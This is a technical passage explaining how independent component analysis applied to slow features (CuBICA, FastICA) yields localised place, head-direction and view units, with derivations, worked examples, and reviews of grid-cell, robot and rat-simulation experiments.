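For their main simulations, Franzius and colleagues used CuBICA, an algorithm from the same research group. Blaschke and Wiskott (2004), in *CuBICA*, measure dependence with cumulants, averages of products of the outputs that are corrected for lower-order effects. For signals with zero mean, the second- and third-order cumulants are

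$$\kappa_{ij} = \langle u_i u_j \rangle, \qquad \kappa_{ijk} = \langle u_i u_j u_k \rangle.$$

The fourth-order cumulant is $\langle u_i u_j u_k u_l \rangle$ minus the value it would have if the signals were Gaussian with the same correlations. A cumulant whose indices are all equal describes a single output. For white data, $\kappa_{iii}$ is the output's skewness, which measures how lopsided its distribution is, and $\kappa_{iiii}$ is its excess kurtosis. Cumulants whose indices are not all equal, called cross-cumulants, describe dependence between outputs. If all the outputs are independent, every cross-cumulant is zero.

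Whitening makes the second-order cross-cumulants vanish. In general no rotation can do the same for all those of third and fourth order, so CuBICA makes them as small as possible overall. A rotation does not change the sum of all squared cumulants of a given order, which means that shrinking the cross-cumulants is equivalent to maximising

$$\Psi = \frac{1}{3!}\sum_i \kappa_{iii}^2 + \frac{1}{4!}\sum_i \kappa_{iiii}^2 .$$

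The algorithm therefore favours outputs that are skewed, have a kurtosis far from zero, or both. A unit that is fully on for 5 per cent of inputs has a skewness of about 4.1, which accounts for roughly a quarter of its contribution to $\Psi$.

CuBICA builds the rotation from turns within the plane of two outputs. For each pair, it computes the necessary cumulants, finds the angle $\phi$ that maximises $\Psi$, turns the two outputs by that angle, and moves on to the next pair. The contrast for a pair depends on the angle in a simple way:

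$$\Psi(\phi) = A_0 + A_4 \cos(4\phi + \phi_4) + A_8 \cos(8\phi + \phi_8).$$

Rotating a pair of outputs by 90 degrees only swaps them and changes one sign, so $\Psi$ repeats every 90 degrees as the angle changes. Blaschke and Wiskott evaluated $\Psi$ at 1,000 angles within one period and chose the angle that gave the highest value. They went through all the pairs several times. Because no rotation they choose can lower $\Psi$, and $\Psi$ has an upper bound, its value must converge. The procedure could in principle stop at a local maximum, though they never observed this.

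The two slow features of the straight track make a small worked example. They are uncorrelated and have no skewness, but the cross-cumulant $\langle y_1^2 y_2 \rangle$ is about 0.71. Turning them by an angle $\phi$ gives

$$\Psi(\phi) \approx 0.205 - 0.023\cos 4\phi + 0.006\cos 8\phi,$$

which rises from 0.188 with no rotation to a maximum of 0.234 at 45 degrees. The new outputs are $\cos 2\theta + \cos\theta$ and $\cos 2\theta - \cos\theta$. One reaches its maximum of 2 at one end of the track and is zero at the other end, and the second is its mirror image. Each has a skewness of 0.75 and a kurtosis of −0.75. Even two slow features are therefore enough for CuBICA to assign one unit to each end, although the peaks are still broad and neither unit is sparse. Kurtosis alone would have left the features as they were, because their original value of −1.5 is further from zero.

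Blaschke and Wiskott also compared several algorithms on artificial mixtures of known sources. In the table, zero error means perfect separation. The first three columns show results for recorded sounds, sources with skewed distributions, and a combination of music and skewed sources. Each set also included one Gaussian source.

| Algorithm | Sounds | Skewed sources | Music and skewed sources | Time for 40 sources |
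|---|---|---|---|---|
| CuBICA, third and fourth order | 0.017 | 0.039 | 0.041 | 230 s |
| CuBICA, fourth order only | 0.016 | 0.31 | 0.11 | 223 s |
| FastICA | 0.016 | 0.040 | 0.11 | 17 s |

CuBICA with both orders was the only method that did well on all three sets. FastICA was much faster, but the researchers had to choose its function $G$ by checking the error, which is impossible when the sources are unknown. For the rat, Franzius and colleagues found qualitatively similar results with CuBICA, FastICA and a direct search for the rotation with the highest kurtosis.

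### What the rotation preserves

Each ICA unit is a weighted sum of the slow features, $u = Qy$. Because $Q$ is a rotation, the slow features can be recovered from the units as $y = Q^T u$. The two sets of outputs therefore span the same space of functions and carry the same information about the rat's configuration. Each ICA unit still has a variance of 1, so the total variance is also the same.

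The two sets are therefore equally good for any unregularised linear readout that uses the whole set. Suppose someone predicts the rat's distance from the west wall as $a^T y + b$, with the weights $a$ and the constant $b$ fitted by least squares. The weights $Qa$ give the same predictions from the ICA units, because $(Qa)^T u = a^T y$. The result also holds for ridge regression, which penalises the sum of the squared weights, because a rotation does not change the length of $a$. It does not hold for methods that penalise the sum of the absolute weights, or for readouts that use only some of the units. ICA may therefore make a representation easier to read without making position easier to decode from the whole set.

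The delta value of ICA unit $i$ is an average of the slow features' delta values, weighted by $Q_{ij}^2$, as it is for any unit-variance mixture of slow features. No unit can therefore be slower than the slowest feature or faster than the fastest. Each feature's weights add up to one across all the units, so the rotation also preserves the sum of the delta values. For the track, the two features have delta values in the ratio 1 to 4, and the two ICA units each have a delta value of 2.5 on the same scale.

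### What the rotation changes

With many features, the units can be much faster than the slowest feature. In a 3:2 room where the rat turns its head quickly, the theoretical delta values of the 16 slowest features lie between 1 and 24.25, in units of the smallest, and average about 11.7. A unit that draws equally on all 16 features therefore has a delta value nearly 12 times that of the slowest one. Slowness determines which features enter the ICA step, but ICA then combines them to make the outputs less Gaussian, and the ordering by slowness is lost.

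Independent component analysis also changes the distribution of each output, which is the purpose of the step. A flat distribution, with values spread between the two extremes, becomes one with a long tail on one side.

The order of the units is arbitrary, because the mixing model is equally valid whichever source comes first. Their signs are also arbitrary, because $r_i$ and $-r_i$ fit the data equally well once the mixing weights change sign. Franzius and colleagues therefore sorted the units by kurtosis and flipped each one where necessary so that the response with the largest absolute value was positive. Without the flip, some place units would appear as a dip in activity at one spot instead of a peak.

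### Linear SFA is itself a form of ICA

ICA can also use the order in which data arrive. Suppose that one signal is pure noise and a second is a copy of it, delayed by one step. The two are independent at any single moment, but they are related. A variant called second-order ICA, which uses no cumulants beyond second order, detects such relationships by requiring different outputs to have zero correlation both at the same moment and at one or more time delays.

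Blaschke, Berkes and Wiskott (2006), in *What is the Relation Between Slow Feature Analysis and Independent Component Analysis?*, proved that linear SFA is equivalent to second-order ICA with a delay of one time step. The proof starts from the relation that also links SFA to the successor representation: in discrete time, the slowest outputs are those that correlate most strongly with their own next values. Let $C$ be the matrix of correlations between whitened signals one step apart, averaged over both directions of time so that it is symmetric. If $q_i$ holds the weights of output $i$, its correlation with its next value is $q_i^T C q_i$. The perpendicular directions that maximise this quantity in turn are the eigenvectors of $C$, starting with the largest eigenvalue. Taking them as the rows of $Q$ gives

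$$Q\, C\, Q^T = \Lambda,$$

where $\Lambda$ is diagonal. This matrix contains the delayed correlations between the outputs, so all the correlations between different outputs are zero. Second-order ICA with one delay looks for exactly this rotation. The only difference is that SFA also sorts the outputs.

Blaschke and Berkes point out in *On the relation between slow feature analysis and independent component analysis* that slowness and independence seem to conflict as goals, since slow signals are more likely than fast ones to be statistically dependent in a recording of limited length. Researchers who simulate protein movements also use second-order ICA, which they call time-lagged independent component analysis. *Collective variable discovery in the age of machine learning* (2021), a review of their methods, notes that it matches SFA when the delay is one step.

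Second-order ICA is equivalent to SFA only when it uses a single delay of one time step. With longer delays, or several at once, its outputs need not be slow. For example, a signal that alternates between −1 and 1 at every step correlates perfectly with its value two steps later. A single delay determines the outputs uniquely only if all the eigenvalues of $C$ are different. Equally slow features have equal eigenvalues, so second-order ICA with a single delay can return mixtures of the sine and cosine of the rat's heading, just as SFA can.

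### Why a second ICA step still changes the outputs

Applying ICA to the outputs of SFA would be redundant if it used the same statistics as SFA, which already performs a kind of ICA. Second-order ICA with a delay of one step would leave the slow features unchanged, apart from their order, their signs and any mixing among equally slow features, because the features are already uncorrelated with one another both at the same moment and one step apart.

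FastICA and CuBICA use different information from SFA, which places no constraint on third- and fourth-order cross-cumulants. This is why the two features of the track could have a cross-cumulant of 0.71. *Identifiability in Blind Source Separation through Stabilizer Shrinkage* (2026) argues that what a method can identify depends on the statistics it enforces, while the choice of algorithm mainly affects how accurately it estimates the answer from limited data. The paper contrasts FastICA with AMUSE, which, like linear SFA, relies on a single delayed correlation matrix.

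Blaschke and colleagues use natural images to illustrate how much the results of ICA and linear SFA can differ. ICA based on higher-order statistics learns filters that respond to small patches of oriented stripes, as some cells in the visual cortex do. Linear SFA learns filters similar to the principal components of the images, and the first of these respond to broad areas of light and dark.

The higher-order step also undoes part of what SFA achieved, because mixing two features of different slowness brings back correlations between outputs one time step apart. In the track example, the rates of change of the two new units have a correlation of 0.6, whereas those of the original features had none. The final units are therefore less independent than the slow features by the standard of second-order ICA, though more independent by that of CuBICA.

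FastICA and CuBICA average over all training frames and, unlike SFA, do not use their order, so shuffling the slow-feature outputs in time before the ICA step would not change the resulting units.

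## Why the sparsest rotation gives units with a single peak

FastICA and CuBICA measure only how each output's values are distributed, without reference to places or directions. Yet from just two slow features, CuBICA assigned one unit to each end of a straight track. This happens because slow features are smooth waves. To be sparse, a weighted sum of these waves must be large in only a small part of the range, and it is largest when all the waves add up in one configuration and cancel elsewhere.

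### How high a unit can rise

ICA keeps every unit at zero mean and unit variance, so $u^2$ always averages 1 over all configurations. A sparse unit has to concentrate this fixed total on few inputs. For example, a unit that is fully on for 5 per cent of inputs gets 95 per cent of its variance from them and has an active value of 4.36. A sine wave with the same variance never exceeds 1.41.

How high a unit can rise in a chosen configuration $s_0$ depends on the slow features available. For weights $w_j$ whose squares add up to one, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

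$$u(s_0) = \sum_j w_j\, g_j(s_0) \;\le\; \sqrt{\sum_j g_j(s_0)^2}\,.$$

The two sides are equal when each weight is proportional to the feature's own value at $s_0$. Features that are positive there get positive weights and features that are negative get negative ones, so every term adds to the peak. Further away, waves of different lengths fall out of step and largely cancel. (A column of the successor representation uses the same weights, except that slower features count for more.)

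Each feature has a variance of 1, so with $N$ features the square of this upper bound averages $N$ over all configurations. A typical bound is therefore about $\sqrt{N}$, which is 2.83 for eight features and 4 for 16. For the two features of the straight track, the bound at either end is $\sqrt{2+2} = 2$, and both CuBICA units reached exactly that height.

In a room, the bound varies with position. With the 16 slowest theoretical features of the 3:2 room, it is about 7.1 in the corners and 3.2 at the centre. All the cosines are at an extreme at the walls, and a field centred on a wall has only half its area inside the room. The sparsest place units should therefore tend to peak in corners and along walls.

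### Why one peak beats two

Kurtosis alone would not rule out a unit with two peaks, but the limited supply of waves makes such a unit less sparse. Take two configurations $s_0$ and $s_1$ that are far enough apart for their lists of feature values to be perpendicular, meaning that $\sum_j g_j(s_0)\,g_j(s_1) = 0$, and suppose that the upper bound is $B$ at both. Any unit then satisfies

$$u(s_0)^2 + u(s_1)^2 \le B^2 ,$$

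so two equal peaks can each reach at most $B/\sqrt{2}$. The fastest available wave limits how narrow a peak can be. A second peak therefore takes up more of the range and leaves less height for the first.

The argument depends on the set of slow features having no large gaps. On a circle, a unit built only from waves with two and four cycles per turn repeats itself after half a turn, so it always has at least two equal peaks. Franzius and colleagues saw a similar effect when they removed the nonlinear expansion from their network. Their place simulation then produced only every second slow feature that the theory predicts, and most units had two or more peaks after ICA.

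### Heading on a circle

The rat's heading is the simplest complete example. In their simulation of a slowly turning rat, Franzius and colleagues gave ICA eight slow features. In theory these are $\sqrt{2}\cos(k\varphi)$ and $\sqrt{2}\sin(k\varphi)$, where $\varphi$ is the heading and the frequency $k$ runs from 1 to 4. At every heading, each frequency adds $2\cos^2(k\varphi) + 2\sin^2(k\varphi) = 2$ to the sum of squares, for a total of 8. The highest possible peak is therefore $\sqrt{8} \approx 2.83$ in every direction.

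The unit that reaches this height at heading $\varphi_0$ is

$$u(\varphi) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \sum_{k=1}^{4} \cos\big(k(\varphi - \varphi_0)\big).$$

It falls to half its maximum about 23 degrees to either side of the peak and to zero at 36 degrees. Beyond that it dips to −1.07 and never rises above 0.11, so it has a single peak by the half-maximum test.

The table shows how this in-phase sum changes with the highest frequency available. The sum's delta values are relative to that of the slowest heading feature.

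| Highest frequency | Slow features | Peak | First zeros, either side | Skewness | Excess kurtosis | Delta value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.41 | 90° | 0 | −1.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.00 | 60° | 0.75 | −0.75 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 8 | 2.83 | 36° | 1.59 | 1.63 | 7.5 |
| 8 | 16 | 4.00 | 20° | 2.63 | 6.81 | 25.5 |

With one frequency, rotating the sine and cosine only shifts the wave around the circle, so every rotation is equally sparse and ICA cannot choose between them. With more frequencies, the single-peaked unit's peak becomes higher and narrower. If the highest frequency is $K$, the peak has height $\sqrt{2K}$ and the first zeros lie $180/(K+1)$ degrees from it. When $K = 4$, a rotation can also produce the two-peaked unit $\cos 2\varphi + \cos 4\varphi$, but its peaks reach only 2.00 and its excess kurtosis is −0.75, compared with 1.63 for the single-peaked unit.

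Work on signals defined on networks of points supports the same argument without video or SFA. Cloninger, Li and Saito (2020), in *Natural Graph Wavelet Packet Dictionaries*, start from wave patterns that describe the shape of a network. For a chain of points, these are cosines, like the slow features of a straight track. They then apply varimax, a rotation from factor analysis that in this case maximises the sum of the fourth powers of all the values. For white features with zero mean, this is the same as maximising the total kurtosis. On a chain of 512 points, the rotation turned groups of cosines into localised patterns that were shifted copies of one another. When varimax can use every wave on the network, each rotated pattern is nonzero at only one point.

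The circle example maximises the height of one peak, which only approximates what ICA maximises. Both criteria align the waves in the same way, because when the strength of each frequency is fixed, lining up all the waves at one heading also maximises skewness and kurtosis. The best strengths differ slightly, because kurtosis rises a little when the waves of frequency 4 get less weight than the others. This difference seems to matter little in practice. In *From Grids to Places*, which used simulated grid cells as inputs, Franzius and colleagues obtained similar results when they replaced ICA with a direct search for the highest peaks under the same constraints.

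### How the units share out the circle

ICA has to choose all eight units together, and they cannot all peak in the same direction. A rotation does not change the length of a list of numbers, so in every configuration

$$\sum_i u_i(s)^2 = \sum_j g_j(s)^2 .$$

At every heading, the squared outputs of the eight units sum to 8. If one unit reaches 2.83, the square root of 8, the other seven must be zero at that heading. Where one unit is quiet, others must respond, so together the units cover the full circle.

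The obvious arrangement would be eight identical units with peaks 45 degrees apart, but the constraints do not allow it. Two copies of the in-phase sum whose peaks are $\delta$ apart have a correlation of

$$\frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{4} \cos(k\delta),$$

which is −0.25 at 45 degrees, while a rotation requires zero. The eight copies would also lose information. Their frequency-4 parts are all the same wave, with alternating signs, so the other wave of that frequency would be missing from the set. No more than four exact copies can be uncorrelated with one another, and these have to be a quarter turn apart.

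If the constant function were available as a ninth feature, nine copies could be placed with their peaks 40 degrees apart. Each would reach a height of 3 and be zero at the peaks of the other eight, and the average product of any two would be zero. SFA's zero-mean constraint removes the constant, which leaves eight units to cover nine evenly spaced positions.

One permitted solution is to take the nine copies, discard one, add half of the discarded copy to each of the other eight, and subtract one half from each. Six of the resulting units have a main peak of about 2.5 and a second bump, a little under half as high, near the discarded copy's position. The two units next to that position each have a single broader peak skewed towards it. All eight pass the half-maximum test, but their shapes differ. ICA may find a different compromise, and noise and uneven movement will change the details.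 Even in ideal conditions, some units have to be broader or less clean than others, because eight units with the same shape would violate the constraints.

### Localised units are not independent

Units that divide up a range in this way depend strongly on one another. If eight independent units were each active for an eighth of the time, all would be silent about 34 per cent of the time, and two or more would be active together about 26 per cent of the time. But the rat always faces exactly one direction, so when one unit is strongly active, the others almost never are.

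The spike process idealises this situation as a list of $n$ numbers with a 1 at a random position and zeros everywhere else. Bénichou and Saito, in *Sparsity vs. Statistical Independence in Adaptive Signal Representations*, proved that for five or more numbers, no rotation makes the list sparser or its numbers less dependent on one another. The numbers still remain dependent, and their mutual information grows with $n$ towards about 1.44 bits. For $n > 2$, no invertible linear transformation can make them independent. Perfectly localised units can therefore be the best ICA solution and still be far from independent.

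Bénichou and Saito also use a rotation that leaves the dependence the same but turns every zero into a nonzero number to show that independence and sparsity are different goals. However, this rotation only subtracts $2/n$ from every number, so it changes the resting value but not the excess kurtosis. Another of their examples separates the two goals more clearly. Two independent quantities, each spread evenly between −1 and 1, fill a square. The most independent axes run parallel to its sides, while the sparsest run along its diagonals.

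Researchers who use ICA to separate patterns of activity in brain scans have argued about whether the algorithms select for independence or sparsity. In *Independent component analysis for brain fMRI does not select for independence*, Daubechies, Roussos and colleagues (2009) studied two widely used algorithms, FastICA and InfoMax. In one simulation, they placed two active rectangles on a grid of 100 by 100 points, with exactly the overlap that independence requires. Both algorithms failed to separate the patterns, but succeeded when the researchers moved the rectangles apart, which made the patterns dependent. They concluded that the algorithms' success depends more on sparsity than on independence.

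Calhoun, Potluru and colleagues disagreed in *Independent Component Analysis for Brain fMRI Does Indeed Select for Maximal Independence* (2013). They found that the patterns in the failed test had an excess kurtosis of only about 0.26 and 0.09, close to that of a Gaussian, and distributions with two humps, which suit neither FastICA nor InfoMax. A more flexible ICA algorithm separated them well. FastICA and InfoMax also did very well with very large rectangles, which are hardly sparse by Daubechies and colleagues' definition. These patterns had an excess kurtosis of about 5.6, and they are sparse by the definition that applies to the rat's units, because they stay near one value almost everywhere.

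This reply explains convincingly why the algorithms failed, but the patterns are still dependent. Calhoun and colleagues accept, as a well-known fact, that ICA can sometimes separate sources that are not strictly independent, and the argument about slow features needs only this. A unit that peaks when the rat faces north-east covers one part of the range of headings and does not represent a separate cause, so ICA's success here is not evidence that the room contains eight or 16 independent things.

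### Slowness and sparsity pull in different directions

The last column of the table shows that localisation conflicts with slowness, since the narrower units are also faster. Lies, Häfner and Bethge (2014), in *Slowness and Sparseness Have Diverging Effects on Complex Cell Learning*, found a similar conflict in image filters, which are patterns of weights that a model applies to small patches of an image. They compared two algorithms that differ only in their objective. Both learn 60 pairs of filters for patches of 121 pixels and add up the two squared responses of each pair. One makes these sums as slow as possible, and the other as sparse as possible.

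When the patches came from an image that shifted at random, the slow filters were waves that crossed the whole patch, and the two waves in each pair were about a quarter of a cycle apart. Natural films gave similar results. The sparse filters were localised. Lies and colleagues give a general reason for the difference. Responding to only a small part of the image is an easy way for a unit to be sparse, but the unit then stops responding as soon as a moving object leaves that part, so slowness favours units that cover large areas.

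Earlier researchers had concluded that slowness and sparsity lead to similar filters. Lies and colleagues explain that some had looked only at filters with broad stripes, which fit few cycles into a small patch whether or not they are localised. Others had combined the two objectives. When Lies and colleagues combined them too, they found a compromise that achieved more than 80 per cent of the possible improvement in both slowness and sparsity, with filters that looked much like those from sparsity alone. Localised filters from a mixed objective are therefore weak evidence that slowness produced them.

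One model seems to contradict this. In 2006, Wyss, König and Verschure reported units resembling place cells from a learning rule based on temporal stability, with no explicit step to make them sparse. Franzius and colleagues found no such units in their own tests with SFA alone, and they suspect that the model contains some hidden mechanism that favours sparseness.

Researchers who study language models have also begun to combine the two goals, using sparse autoencoders. These are small networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sparse combination of many learned directions. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) encourages one group of directions to respond consistently over a stretch of text and lets the rest follow the remaining fluctuations. The training objective also discourages similar responses to unrelated samples, which keeps the slow group from becoming constant, much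 as the unit-variance constraint does in SFA. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) learns a separate time scale for each direction. In the two language models it covers, the fastest half of the directions were easier to explain from their momentary activity than the slowest 1 per cent.

SFA followed by ICA optimises slowness first and then sparseness, so it does not have to trade them off in a single objective. Because the rotation preserves the sum of the delta values, the localised units are on average exactly as slow as the features they replace. (This does not hold for the measure used by Lies and colleagues, who computed slowness after squaring and adding the responses, because rotating the filters can change the total.) SFA has to come first because linear SFA applied after ICA would rotate the localised units back into the original slow features, apart from signs and mixtures of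 equally slow ones.

The choice of how many slow features to keep still involves a trade-off. On the circle, going from 8 to 16 features moves the first zeros in from 36 to 20 degrees but makes the average delta value 3.4 times as large. In a room, the extra features may also depend on heading, which ICA can then mix with position in a single unit.

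## Experiments on simulated grid patterns and on video

The simplest test of the ICA step uses simulated grid cells, without SFA or video. In *From Grids to Places*, Franzius and colleagues applied ICA to these cells and counted how many outputs had a single peak.

### One hundred grid cells and one linear layer

In rats, the firing spots of a grid cell lie 39 to 73 cm apart on average, and the orientation and position of the lattice vary from cell to cell. The researchers built 100 artificial cells from bell-shaped spots on hexagonal lattices. They moved the spots slightly, varied their shapes and strengths, and added noise, so that the patterns looked about as irregular as recorded ones. A virtual rat moved around an enclosure, which gave 200,000 readings of all 100 cells. CuBICA computed 100 outputs from these readings, each a weighted sum of the grid cells' activity.

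The average kurtosis rose from 2.8 for the grid cells to 27.3 for the outputs. A unit that is either fully on or fully off would have to be on for only about 3 per cent of the time to score 27.3. (The paper does not specify whether its kurtosis values have 3 subtracted, but for a value this large it makes little difference.)

By the half-maximum test, which counts connected areas of strong activity, 75 of the 100 outputs had a single peak, 6 had a few, and 19 had no clear structure. Most fields were about as large as the smallest grid-cell spots, which fits the argument that the finest pattern in the input limits how narrow a peak can be. With more grid cells the fields became smaller, and with too few a unit could have several fields. The sparser units had higher peaks, which were more often at the border of the enclosure. Unlike cosines, grid-cell patterns do not generally reach an extreme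 along the walls, so the more likely explanation here is that the wall cuts off part of the field.

The researchers also tried five other ways of choosing the weights.

| Method | Mean kurtosis | Units with a single peak |
|---|---|---|
| ICA | 27.3 | 75% |
| Competitive learning | 10.2 | 60% |
| Weights copied from samples | 9.9 | 49% |
| Random mixtures | not reported | 0% |
| Principal component analysis | not reported | 0% |
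| SFA | not reported | 0% |

Copying weights from samples takes almost no computation. Each unit gets its own location, and its weights are the firing rates of the grid cells there. If the inputs were uncorrelated and had equal variances, these weights would give the highest possible peak at that location, by the Cauchy–Schwarz argument. Grid cells meet these conditions only roughly, and the method does not prevent units with neighbouring locations from responding together.

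Competitive learning starts from the copied weights. The units compete for each input, and only the winners learn from it. This reduced the average absolute correlation between units from 0.189 to 0.014 and raised the share of single-peaked units from 49 to 60 per cent. Kurtosis hardly changed, so the units became more localised without becoming much sparser.

Random mixtures, principal component analysis and SFA produced no units with only one or two peaks, and the results were qualitatively the same in all five simulations. SFA returned patterns with few oscillations first and finer ones later, as the theory of slow features predicts. Like ICA, all three methods turn 100 signals into 100 others by an invertible linear transformation, so the four sets of outputs carry the same information. The test therefore isolates the choice of axes as the cause of localisation, which makes it the strongest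 experimental evidence for the ICA step.

The weights ICA finds are specific to one set of grid patterns. Some evidence suggests that the lattices of different grid cells shift relative to one another when a rat enters a new environment. When the researchers simulated such a shift, previously localised units showed patterns like those of random mixtures. The place fields could be restored only if the lattices shifted in a coordinated way or the network learned new weights. The researchers consider the second more likely, since copying samples gives usable weights almost at once.

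The grid cells were specified in advance, and their activity already did not depend on the rat's heading. The researchers acknowledge that this moves much of the difficulty of forming place fields to an earlier stage.

### Place, heading and view units from video

In the full video model, Franzius and colleagues used three layers of SFA to extract slow features from the video and put one ICA node on top. The ICA node received only a small number of these features, and what its outputs responded to depended on how the simulated rat had moved.

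For a rat that turned its head quickly, at a relative rotational speed of 32, the researchers applied ICA to the 16 slowest features. The 16 outputs did not vary with heading. Most had a single peak, each at a different position on the floor, and the less sparse ones had larger fields or several peaks. The researchers compare these units to the place cells of the rat hippocampus.

At a relative rotational speed of 0.08, ICA received eight slow features of heading. Most of the eight outputs responded to a single direction, wherever the rat was, and the less sparse ones had broader tuning curves, as expected of eight uncorrelated units. In real animals, head-direction cells have tuning curves roughly 60 to 150 degrees wide, depending on the brain area. The ideal single-peaked unit made from eight slow features is 72 degrees wide between its zeros, at the narrow end of that range.

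In a third simulation, the animal kept its eyes on a point on the wall while it walked around. The point drifted along the wall as slowly as the heading had changed in the previous simulation, and the animal's position and the viewed point together determined its heading. Mathematically, this is the same problem as before with the viewed point in place of the heading, so the theory predicts the same features. ICA produced units that each responded to one part of the wall from anywhere in the room, like the spatial-view cells of primates. One was active only when the animal looked at the bottom left corner.

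These view units look simple and localised only when their responses are plotted with the viewed point held fixed. When the researchers plotted the responses for fixed head directions, as they had for the place and heading units, the pattern was hard to make out, and some of the underlying slow features appeared as diagonal stripes across the floor. An observer who did not know that the animal was fixating points on the wall could easily have concluded that the units had no clear meaning.

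The last simulation used a track ten times as long as it was wide, and ICA received ten slow features. Two of the ten resulting units were active only at the southern end, whichever way the rat faced. Two others responded in the middle of the track, mostly regardless of direction. The remaining six each responded at one position and in one direction of travel, and most place cells recorded on such tracks are also direction-specific. The six slowest features were nearly independent of direction, so at most four direction-dependent features were enough to make six ICA units direction-specific.

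In all four simulations, the evidence for localisation consists of maps of each unit's activity. The researchers write that most units in the first two simulations have a single peak, but they give no kurtosis values and, unlike for the grid cells, no count. The 75 per cent from the grid test does not apply to these simulations, because that test used 100 inputs with a different spatial structure.

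The paper measures how much a unit's output varies with position and with heading. These measurements show whether a unit is insensitive to position or to heading, but they cannot show whether it is localised. In a room that the rat visits evenly, a slow feature that rises from one wall to the other gets the same positional score as a compact place unit, because both have a variance of 1 and neither depends on heading.

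The results do not seem to depend on fine details of the set-up. The researchers obtained similar units with a field of view of only 60 degrees, and with smaller or greyscale images, as long as these had at least a few hundred pixels. About 5,000 frames were enough for the qualitative results if the rat's path crossed and spanned the whole room a few times. With too little data, the outputs varied slowly along the path used for training but not along other paths.

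### A robot model without an explicit sparse step

*A Model of the Ventral Visual System Based on Temporal Stability* (Wyss, König and Verschure, 2006) reports units that are the main evidence against the claim that slowness needs a separate sparse step. *Just a Few Computational Principles Generate a Realistic Model* (Gross, 2006) presents the work as a test of two computational functions on data that a mobile robot collected.

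Antonelo and Schrauwen summarise the model in *Learning Slow Features with Reservoir Computing for Biologically-inspired Robot Localization*. The robot drove at random through a rectangular area with visual cues and recorded 16-by-16-pixel images. A stack of layers learned from these images, with an objective that rewarded outputs for being stable over time and uncorrelated with one another. Each unit also had a local memory, a fading trace of its own recent activity. After training, the model showed properties of place cells.

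Temporal stability is close to the slowness that SFA optimises, so one would expect patterns that spread across the whole area, as in the grid-cell test. Franzius and colleagues suspect a hidden sparsifying mechanism in the robot model, but they did not identify it, so their explanation is a conjecture.

Antonelo and Schrauwen point out that the robot model learns by repeated small adjustments and, unlike SFA, can settle in a local optimum. Its units may therefore not be the slowest available.

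Another possibility is that the robot model's learning rule only adds up the speeds of all its units while keeping them uncorrelated with equal variances. Because a rotation preserves the sum of the delta values, every rotation of the slow features would then score equally well, including one that produces localised units. SFA, by contrast, ranks its outputs by slowness, which singles out the spread-out patterns. Without this ranking, even a weak side effect of the learning rule could be enough to favour localisation, and the robot model's results would be compatible with the theory.

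Field size also matters. *Robot Navigation using Reinforcement Learning and Slow Feature Analysis* (2012), a thesis comparing the two models, describes the robot's units as independent of orientation and similar to "(big) place cells". Big fields need only a few slow features, as the two broad peaks on the straight track showed. The disagreement may therefore be smaller than it appears, because a rule that produces large, single-peaked fields does not necessarily do everything that ICA does with 16 features.

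### Robots that sense only distances

*Unsupervised Learning in Reservoir Computing* (Antonelo and Schrauwen, 2009) tested SFA and ICA on a simulated robot that had no camera, only 17 noisy, short-range distance sensors facing forwards. The robot drove through a maze with 64 marked locations. Many places in a maze give similar readings, so a single set of readings does not determine where the robot is. The theory of slow features assumes that the input does determine the configuration, as an image of the textured room did.

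The researchers solved this problem with a 400-unit reservoir, a network of randomly connected units whose weights stay fixed. Because activity circulates in the network and fades gradually, its state depends on recent sensor readings as well as current ones. SFA still computed its outputs from the reservoir's state at a single moment, but that state contained information about where the robot had just been.

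Linear SFA extracted 70 slow features, many of which responded in several parts of the maze, and FastICA turned them into 70 units. The researchers set aside 11 units whose output never reached 4.5 and sorted the others by location. A plot of the sorted units over time closely resembled a plot of the robot's actual locations, and in a close-up of the first 20 units, only one was active at almost any moment. Most units responded to a place only when the robot travelled in a particular direction. The researchers repeated the experiment more than 15 times with new random reservoirs and found no visible change in the quality of the units.

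This evidence is again mostly visual, but the threshold of 4.5 provides some further support. An on-off unit with a variance of 1 can reach 4.5 only if it is on less than about 5 per cent of the time, so the 59 remaining units must have had rare, strong responses. However, a unit with two small fields would also reach the threshold.

The method failed when the researchers removed the reservoir and connected the sensors directly to SFA with a quadratic expansion. The resulting plot was blurred, and one unit responded to several similar places. However, this comparison also changed the sampling rate and the number of units.

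The later paper, *Learning Slow Features with Reservoir Computing for Biologically-inspired Robot Localization*, also measured how accurately the robot's position could be estimated from 128 ICA units. It used a Bayesian method that finds the most probable position from the average activity of each unit at each position. In a simulated maze of 800 by 600 distance units, the mean error was 17.2 distance units. It rose to 108 when 11 obstacles moved at random, sometimes blocking the robot's way.

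They also used a real robot, a wheeled e-puck 7 cm across with eight infrared distance sensors. It drove for about 11 hours through three rooms and a corridor, in an area of 120 by 90 cm. The mean error was 11 cm with a reservoir and 23 cm when a short time window and a quadratic expansion replaced it. The error stayed low when they added noise of up to about 10 or 15 per cent to the sensor readings, but at 20 per cent and above the readings were no longer useful.

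These errors show that the 128 units together encode position, but not that each unit encodes one place. ICA only rotates the slow features, so the position information was there before the ICA step, and the paper does not report an error for the slow features themselves. The Bayesian method also assumes that the units are statistically independent. Units that divide up a maze between them are not independent, so the good results do not confirm that assumption. SFA and ICA used no labels, but the researchers chose some of the network's settings by minimising the position error, which required the robot's true position.

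In the reservoir experiments, SFA had access to a fading memory, but its features still responded in several places until ICA recombined them. Memory alone is therefore unlikely to explain why the earlier robot model by Wyss, König and Verschure produced localised units, although the two models store the past in different parts of the network.

### Six rat experiments in simulation

In *Modeling place field activity with hierarchical slow feature analysis*, Schönfeld and Wiskott (2015) compared the video model with published recordings from rodents. They trained the lower two SFA layers once, on 100,000 frames from various virtual mazes. For each of six types of experiment, they then trained the top SFA layer and an ICA layer with 32 outputs on video from a virtual copy of the apparatus.

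| Experiment | What changed | What the 32 units did |
|---|---|---|
| Cue rotation | A white card on the wall of a round arena moved by 90 degrees | The fields rotated with the card, and 31 units had a single field |
| Cue removal | One or two of the three white cards in a square box disappeared | Fields near a missing card usually weakened most, and some moved or split |
| Linear track | The rat ran back and forth | 9 units were direction-sensitive, 12 responded in both directions and 11 were silent |
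| Rhombus path | The rat followed a fixed path in both directions in an open arena | 16 units had a clear field in one direction and little or no activity in the other |
| Morphing | A familiar square box changed in steps into a familiar round one | About half the units had a field in each shape, and the fields faded gradually |
| Scaling | A familiar box of 120 by 60 cm changed its proportions or size | Many fields stretched, moved or split, and two units lost their localised response |

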